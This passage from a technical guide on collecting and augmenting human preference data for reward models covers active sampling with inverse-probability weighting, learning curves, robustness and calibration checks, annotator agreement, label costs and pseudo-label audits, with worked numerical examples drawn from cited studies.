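Labels on selected pairs don't represent the whole pool. In the example, if people judge only the pairs with uncertain machine labels, they find 40 percent of those labels wrong, while the true figure for the pool is 28 percent. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to choose pairs by uncertainty and still get valid estimates. Every pair needs some chance of selection, and the analysis gives more weight to pairs that had a smaller chance.

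Suppose the team draws 200 of the 4,000 confident pairs and 800 of the 6,000 unsure ones. On average, people will find 20 errors in the confident group and 320 in the unsure group. A confident pair had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each error there stands for 20. An unsure pair had a 1 in 7.5 chance, so each error there stands for 7.5:

20 × 20 + 320 × 7.5 = 400 + 2,400 = 2,800

This is the correct total for the pool. The same method can correct any average a team calculates from machine labels, such as how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old one's. The team starts with the average of the machine labels and adds the weighted average of the corrections. If the uncertainty scores are good, the result has a smaller margin of error than a random sample of the same size would give.

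Poor uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse than random sampling. If a pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors, so a single unexpected answer can change the estimate a great deal. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a more cautious way to sample. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead presents a method that learns from data how strongly selection should depend on the scores. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several predictors that differ in cost and accuracy.

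These methods estimate quantities rather than train reward models, but they are useful in a training pipeline. If a team sends each confident pair to human review with a small, known probability, it can use the resulting human labels both for training and to measure the error rate of its pseudo-labels. It can't measure that error rate if it sets a strict confidence cut-off and collects no human labels above it.

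### The comparisons that are missing

To find out whether active learning and augmentation help each other, a study needs four versions with the same number of human labels: random or active queries, each with and without augmentation. It can then calculate

(active − random, both with augmentation) − (active − random, both without augmentation)

A positive result means each method makes the other more useful. Zero means their gains add up, and a negative result means they overlap. The table shows which versions the preference studies include.

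| Study | Random, no augmentation | Active, no augmentation | Random, with augmentation | Active, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Missing | Yes (PEBBLE) | Missing | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Missing | Yes | Yes |
| RLTHF | Missing | Missing | Yes, but with simpler training | Yes |
| CoAct | Yes | Yes | Missing | Yes |
| Skywork ablation | Yes | Missing | Yes | Missing |

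None of the five papers tests all four versions, but two lack only one. To add the missing version, Chen and colleagues would have to train a policy directly on the expert's scores for the k-center queries, and CoAct needs a run with random queries and self-labelled pairs. SURF lacks the two versions with random queries, which would need only computing because the same program labels every query. RLTHF most needs a baseline that picks queries at random and keeps the same repetition and filtering. It also lacks the versions without augmentation, which would train on the few human labels alone.

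The studies that combine random queries with augmentation suggest that augmentation produces most of the improvement. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the labelling model raised the gain from less than 0.1 points to more than one point, while better queries added a few tenths at most. But k-center is only one rule for choosing queries, and a rule based on the labelling model's mistakes might have done better.

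### Evidence that the gains overlap

Research on image classification has tested all four versions, and the results give reasons for doubt. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Without augmentation, the best active rule beat random selection by 3.2 points. With strong augmentation, such as cropping, flipping and covering parts of the images, every method improved greatly and the active rules finished within 0.4 points of each other.

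Semi-supervised training, which also learns from the unlabelled images, mattered more than the choice of which images to label. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it almost matched what the active rules achieved with 20,000 labels. Adding the best active rule to semi-supervised training gained another 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but the same rule struggled to match random selection on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

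Mittal and colleagues also tested a task with more expensive labels, outlining the objects in a photograph. Active selection gained 1.1 points over random selection in ordinary training. Semi-supervised training with labels for randomly chosen images gained 4.1 points, and no active selection rule improved on that.

Siméoni, Budnik and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking deep active learning* (2019). The table shows the percentage of images their classifiers got right.

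| Number of labels | Selection | Trained on labelled images only | Trained on unlabelled images as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Random | 36.7 | 50.7 |
| 200 | k-center | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2,000 | Random | 75.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 | k-center | 76.4 | 85.0 |

With 200 labels, k-center was 2.6 points ahead of random selection in ordinary training, but 2.6 points behind when training also used the unlabelled images. The formula gives −5.2, a strong overlap, although results with unlabelled images varied by two or three points between runs. With 2,000 labels, k-center led by 1.3 points without the unlabelled images and 1.5 with them, so the two gains were roughly additive.

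The number of labels does not fully explain when the gains overlap. Mittal and colleagues also used up to 2,000 labels on CIFAR-10, in batches of 250, and random selection did best with semi-supervised training. Their training method and classifiers were different.

Mittal and colleagues suspect that active selection does harm by making the labelled examples unrepresentative. Semi-supervised training would make this worse, because it extends what the model learns from labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones. A label on an ordinary photograph of a cat helps with thousands of others, far more than a label on a blurred cat behind a fence. Preference data could have the same problem. If people judge only close or unusual comparisons, the reward model will have little human evidence about the ordinary ones it has to label. Having people judge some randomly chosen pairs as well would reduce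 this risk.

The image results may not fully carry over to reward models. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from a lot of unlabelled text, so the first few labels may matter less than they do for an image classifier. Unlike a photograph of a cat, a preference comparison may also have no single correct label, because two people can reasonably disagree about which response is better.

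In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found that almost every mixture of human and synthetic preference data did worse than the better of the two sources alone. They trained three models on a budget of $13,000, assuming that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair one or two cents. In their mixtures, 95 to 99 percent of the budget went to human data. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the win rate against reference summaries was 0.72 with the best synthetic set, 0.59 with human data, and 0.52 to 0.56 with the mixtures.

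A shortage of synthetic pairs can't explain this, because even 1 percent of the budget bought about 6,700 synthetic summaries, and synthetic data alone had produced most of its improvement with fewer. So adding nearly 10,000 human-labelled pairs seems to have made the policy worse. One likely reason is that the training procedure taught the models to imitate the preferred responses before applying DPO. The human-labelled summaries were old ones from another dataset, so the policy had to imitate two different sources at once.

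The experiment did not use active selection, and its human and machine labels covered different responses, so it is weak evidence against pipelines such as RLTHF, where people and a model label pairs from the same pool. But it shows that a team should not assume a mixture will beat the better of its two sources, and should train on each source alone before paying for more of both.

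## How to decide between new labels and augmentation

Before a team spends most of its budget, it can run a few cheap tests to find out what its reward model lacks. It should first hold out a test set, because nearly all of these tests use it.

### Set aside random comparisons for testing

For the test set, the team draws random prompts of the kind the finished model will have to answer, samples two responses to each from the current policy, and has people judge the pairs. These comparisons stay out of training, and no acquisition rule may choose them, because it would pick unusual pairs. The team should also separate the test prompts before augmenting anything, because a reworded copy of a test pair in the training set would reveal that pair's label.

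The size of the test set determines how small a difference the team can detect. At an accuracy near 70 percent, 500 pairs give a margin of error of about 4 points and 2,000 pairs give about 2 points. Testing two models on the same pairs is more precise than testing them on different pairs, because only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If only the new model is right on 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the old model is right on 40, the new model leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point.

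Test labels need more care than training labels, since they affect every later decision. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. They used one human label for each of the 3,800 training comments, but three or six for each of the 1,200 test comments. An expert relabelled 120 test comments without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with the majority label on 88 percent of them. Where the earlier annotators were unanimous, the expert agreed with them on 96 percent.

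### Plot accuracy against the number of human labels

Next, the team trains on random subsets of its human labels, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs, and measures accuracy on the test set. Drawing several subsets of each size shows how much accuracy varies by chance. If accuracy is 62, 65 and 68 percent, each doubling adds three points. The next three points would take about 4,000 more labels, and the three after that 8,000.

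A rising curve is a reason to collect more human labels. A flat one means more labels of the same kind will probably not help, but it does not show why. The model may rely on misleading features, or it may already predict people's choices about as well as anyone could. The remaining tests help distinguish these cases.

Results from a small number of labels can be misleading. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human-labelled summaries and measured how often a judge preferred its summaries to reference summaries. The win rate was 0.41 before training, 0.20 with 230 pairs, 0.28 with 769, 0.42 with 6,000 and 0.53 with 12,000. They suggest that a small training set can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The two other models they trained could barely summarise at first and showed no such dip. A team whose model already does the task fairly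 well should therefore not reject human data because the first few hundred labels made it worse.

The team should also train a policy at two or three points on the curve. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the aim is to get better responses rather than to predict labels better.

### Edit the responses and score them again

A reward model should rank two responses the same way after an edit that makes no difference to people. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reward models with 28 kinds of edit, such as putting spaces around punctuation, paraphrasing, adding typos and renaming the variables in a program. Most of the edits reduced accuracy. In RewardBench's math questions, every correct response puts its answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats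 reduced accuracy from over 95 percent to as little as 73 percent.

A team can run the same test by editing both responses in each of its own test pairs. It should count reversed rankings as well as the change in accuracy. If an edit makes 80 correct rankings wrong and 60 wrong ones correct, accuracy on 1,000 pairs falls by only 2 points, although the model reversed its ranking of 140 pairs.

Frequent reversals are a reason to use transformation. One remedy Wu and colleagues tried was to add paraphrases to the training data. The other was to penalise the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on the original inputs, then on the edited ones.

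| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases added | Penalty on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Both remedies made the drop smaller in every category, and the penalty worked better than adding paraphrases. But both lowered accuracy on the original inputs, and in the safety category they lowered accuracy on the edited inputs too. The drop shrank there only because accuracy fell more on the original inputs than on the edited ones. A team should therefore compare both accuracies before and after a transformation, not just the gap between them.

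### Check calibration on the target prompts

A reward model's average benchmark score may not reflect its accuracy on the prompts a team cares about. *DualEval* (2026) compares a public reward model's choices with real human preferences, and they agreed on 71 percent of mathematics pairs but only 57 percent of coding pairs. With 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the coding result is barely distinguishable from chance.

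Calibration matters because pseudo-labelling and many acquisition rules use the model's probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) describes a simple check. The researchers used half of a benchmark to fit two numbers, a and b, in

confidence = σ(a × score difference + b)

They then compared confidence with accuracy on the other half. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was below 3 percent. To calculate it, a team groups pairs by confidence and averages the groups' gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose the model is 90 percent confident on half the test pairs and right on 80 percent of them, and 60 percent confident on the other half and right on 58 percent. The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. Most of it comes from the confident half, which would also supply the pseudo-labels.

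Refitting a and b can correct overconfidence without changing which response the model ranks higher, as long as b is zero or very small. It does not improve a model that ranks the pairs badly.

A judge can also agree with the majority and still be far too confident. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) measures this by comparing the entropy of people's choices with that of the model's choices over repeated runs. If people split 70 to 30, their entropy is 0.88 bits. A model that picks the majority's choice in 95 percent of its runs has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so its choices reflect little of the disagreement. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), training judges to reproduce the spread of human preferences worked better than asking them to state their confidence, which still left large errors.

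### Measure how often people agree

At least two people should judge the same random pairs without seeing each other's answers. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a check by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each task. They agreed on 80 percent of the helpfulness pairs (κ = 0.58) and 60 percent of the summary pairs (κ = 0.21). Annotators choosing at random would agree about half the time. With 50 pairs per task, each percentage has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

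Agreement also limits how accurate any model can be. If a share p of people prefer the more popular response, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction matches one person's label with probability p. When agreement averages A over all pairs, the highest possible accuracy against single labels therefore lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is at the upper end of the range if every pair is equally contested, and at the lower end if some pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly. The range is 80 to 89 percent for 80 percent agreement and 60 to 72 percent for 60 percent agreement. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy may therefore have a lot of room to improve at 80 percent agreement and almost none at 60 percent.

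When agreement is low, better instructions should come before new labels or augmentation. Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and kappa was only 0.175. They then asked separately whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in later rounds was 0.43 to 0.49 on a similar measure, although these rounds used different comments and annotators who had passed a qualification test. For preference data, a team could ask separately which response is more accurate and which is clearer, and state how much each should count.

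Repeated labels help find the cause of disagreement and make the test set reliable, but they are often a poor way to enlarge the training set. Suppose people are right 75 percent of the time and the budget covers 3,000 labels. The CoAct paper weights noisy labels by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. By that measure, labelling 3,000 pairs once is worth 750 perfect labels, while labelling 1,000 pairs three times and keeping the majority answer is worth only about 470. The calculation assumes random errors, so it does not apply if annotators have misunderstood the task.

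### From findings to actions

| Finding | What to do first |
|---|---|
| The team has a new domain or a changed policy, and accuracy on its test pairs is low | Collect human labels on the current policy's responses to the target prompts |
| Accuracy keeps rising with more human labels | Collect more, and use active selection if it will pay for itself |
| Harmless edits reverse many rankings | Add transformed pairs that target those features |
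| The reward model is accurate and well calibrated, and many prompts have no labels | Add pseudo-labels and have people check a sample |
| Annotators often disagree | Improve the instructions and repeat some labels |
| The team cannot collect new labels | Filter and augment the existing data |

When several of these findings apply at once, annotator agreement comes first, because every other test relies on human labels. New labels for a changed domain or policy come next, since a reward model that scores the new responses wrongly would also pseudo-label them wrongly. Transformation should come before pseudo-labelling, so that the pseudo-labels don't reproduce the reward model's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers.

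New labels should usually be on responses from the policy or closely related models. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to mean responses from the current family of models. A small update to the policy therefore does not make all the old labels useless. The team can check whether they are still useful by having people label a few hundred of the new policy's responses and comparing accuracy on those with accuracy on the old test set.

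With a closed dataset, augmentation is the only way to get more pairs, but it also copies any wrong labels, so a team should first train on the dataset alone to see if it helps. Banerjee and colleagues did this with SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. The trained models did worse than the untrained ones in all three model families, and restricting the topics or filtering by score did not fix this. Adding more pairs may not help either. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data and saw almost no improvement.

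### Expert domains, rare harms and individual preferences

In expert domains, ordinary annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. To check for this, a team can have a specialist relabel about a hundred of the annotators' comparisons, as Hakimi and colleagues did. If the specialist often disagrees with a clear majority of annotators, the budget should go to specialists, even though each label costs more. Specialists can agree with each other, too. Two AI researchers who compared research ideas for *IdeaReward* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84 before they discussed their answers, though their agreement may be unusually high because they worked on the same project.

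Rare harms hardly appear in a random test set. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, 2,000 random prompts will contain about two, with a 14 percent chance of containing none. The team needs a separate test set of dangerous prompts, either found with a classifier or written by people, and should report those results separately. Active selection is more promising for these prompts than for ordinary ones because random sampling misses so many of them.

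A classifier that searches for rare cases can also miss some. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to discard comments that were not about immigration. GPT-5.2 then checked 500 of the discarded comments and found no mistakes. When a check of n random items finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.6 percent here. The filter had discarded about 252,000 comments, so it could have missed around 1,500 relevant ones, even if GPT-5.2 made no errors.

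For individual preferences, the team has to find out whether disagreement comes from taste or carelessness. It can ask the same people to judge some pairs again a week later, without showing them their earlier answers. If they repeat 90 percent of their own choices but agree with other people on only 65 percent of the pairs, their tastes probably differ. If they repeat only 68 percent, the task is unclear or the responses are too similar.

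If users' tastes differ, more labels from the general population will not teach the model what each person likes. The team needs some labels from every user or group it wants to serve, and separate test results for each. If 80 percent of users like short answers and 20 percent like long ones, a model that always prefers the short answer is 80 percent accurate overall but always wrong for the minority. Pseudo-labels from the same model would make the problem worse.

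### What a human label costs

Most of a label's price is pay for the annotator's time, so the price depends on what the annotator has to read and write. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators could rate about 90 pairs of programs an hour, but only six when they also had to explain their choices. The table shows several published prices.

| Type of label | Price | Source |
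|---|---|---|
| Skywork pairs, 10 seconds to 5 minutes each | $0.10–0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers' preference data, estimated from a 2022 project | $1.30–1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Preference data in general | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | Lambert's book |
| Pairs of programs, rating only | About €0.16 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
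| Pairs of programs, with written reasons | About €2.50 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |

These figures do not all cover the same costs. For example, the estimate by Banerjee and colleagues includes only annotators' pay, and the prices for programs are the annotators' hourly wage divided by the number of pairs they judge per hour.

Asking annotators for more detail can make each training pair cheaper. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long responses took annotators 419 seconds. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked raised the time to 455 seconds, but yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one. At $15 an hour, this lowers the price per pair from $1.75 to $0.18. The extra pairs are synthetic, one for each disliked passage, so together the pairs contain less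 than ten times as much human information as one ordinary comparison.

Machine labels usually cost far less than human labels, but not always. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic pair, including the cost of writing the responses. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example if it used 10,000 tokens, while three crowdworkers' labels for one example cost £0.41. A model on the team's own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

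Large purchases also involve waste and delays. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and expects teams to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. If a team discards a quarter of its labels, labels bought at $1 each cost $1.33 per usable label. Vendors may also need weeks of notice for work on mathematics or code.

### When active selection pays for itself

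Active selection is worth its cost if

labels saved × price per label > extra computing + cost of delay

Suppose a team would need 6,000 randomly chosen labels to reach its target. If selection makes each label g times as useful, the team needs 6,000/g labels instead.

| Efficiency gain | Labels needed | Labels saved | Saving at $1 per label | Saving at $0.01 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 5,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
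| Sixfold | 1,000 | 5,000 | $5,000 | $50 |

If selection adds $600 of computing and two days of delay that cost $1,000 each, the extra cost is $2,600. At $1 per label, the sixfold gain leaves the team $2,400 better off, and the 1.2-fold gain leaves it $1,600 worse off. The team breaks even at a gain of about 1.8. At $10 per label, even the 1.2-fold gain saves $10,000 on labels, well above the extra cost. At one cent per label, all 6,000 random labels cost only $60, so no selection rule could recover the extra cost.

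Published gains from active selection vary widely. In the thirty-model study, it matched random selection with as little as one-sixth of the data, while Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from a selection rule that took about 20 times as long per cycle. A team therefore has to measure the gain on its own data. It can spend part of the budget labeling randomly chosen examples and an equal part labeling actively selected ones, then compare the two learning curves. The randomly chosen examples also help to train the model and check its calibration.

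The trial should use batches as large as the real ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* updated the model after every 50 labels, which would mean 120 rounds for 6,000 labels. A vendor that delivers weekly for six weeks allows only six rounds of 1,000, and the selection rule may save fewer labels when the model is updated less often.

When machine labels are good enough, labelling everything is usually simpler. In a study by Hakimi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of 25,974 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the larger machine-labelled set did better, and active selection had no reliable advantage over random selection. However, the task was detecting hostility, not predicting preferences.

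### How to audit pseudo-labels

To check the pseudo-labels that the team plans to train on, people should label a random sample of the same examples without seeing the model's choices. If 90 of 100 pseudo-labels are right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the 95 percent interval is about 84 to 96 percent. With 360 right out of 400, the interval narrows to about 87 to 93 percent.

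By the same weighting as before, 4,000 pseudo-labels are worth about 1,850 perfect labels if 84 percent are right and about 3,390 if 96 percent are right. Both figures are too high if the errors follow a pattern, because adding more pseudo-labels averages out random errors but reinforces a shared bias. Lambert describes synthetic data as biased but not very noisy, and human preference data as noisy but not very biased.

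The people who check the labels also make mistakes. If they are wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the model, and agree with 82 percent of its labels, the labels' true accuracy is (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 90 percent. Having several people judge each audited pair makes this correction smaller.

A team can divide the pseudo-labels into confidence bands and check a random sample from each, provided it weights the results by band size, as in the earlier example with confident and unsure pairs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that this works even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, the typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when they sampled all bands equally. Equal sampling used too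 many checks on bands that contained few answers.

A second language model is rarely a good substitute for human checks. Suppose this judge accepts 95 percent of correct labels but also 60 percent of wrong ones. If 90 percent of the labels are correct, its verdicts are right about 90 percent of the time, even though it misses most of the errors. By the formula in the same paper, measuring its error rates well enough to correct for them would take more than five times as many human labels as a direct audit. Using a judge took fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge on the text questions, and in none on a second test with images.

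The team should decide the size of the audit in advance if it can. If it checks the result after every batch and stops when it likes the answer, an ordinary 95 percent interval is no longer reliable. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 percent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents intervals that stay valid however often a team checks. On Chatbot Arena data, this method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. An ordinary random sample of a fixed size needs at most 385 for the same width.

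### Signs of failure and when to stop

Active selection is failing if, after several batches, its learning curve on the random test set is no higher than that of random selection. The reason is often visible in the chosen pairs, which may be near-copies of each other, contain garbled text, or cause much more disagreement among annotators than random pairs do. The team can try one other selection rule before returning to random selection. For example, D-optimal selection levelled off on Anthropic's dialogues, so a team that starts with it may do better by switching to near-ties later.

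If accuracy rises on edited pairs but falls on the original human-labelled pairs, the team should use fewer edited pairs or drop the type of edit responsible. With pseudo-labels, the usual sign of a problem is that more pairs pass the confidence threshold each round while their audited accuracy falls. Going back to the previous round's model stops the decline, and new human labels on the kinds of pairs the model got wrong can correct the cause.

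Counting responses that stop mid-sentence may reveal problems in the policy before a full evaluation. When Banerjee and colleagues increased the budget for synthetic helpfulness data to $1,000, the share of such responses from Olmo-3-7B rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent, and its win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794. The count takes almost no effort at each checkpoint, but a low number does not prove that training is going well. It is also unreliable when the training data omits final full stops, as many of the human-written summaries did.

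The team can stop buying labels when two batches in a row improve the test result by less than its margin of error, unless the model is still recovering from an early dip. Before then, it can compare the cost of gaining one point of accuracy through new labels and through augmentation. In the earlier learning curve, the next three points would take 4,000 labels, or about $1,330 per point at $1 per label. If a trial of pseudo-labels gains one point for $300, including the audit, the team should use pseudo-labels next and then measure both costs again.
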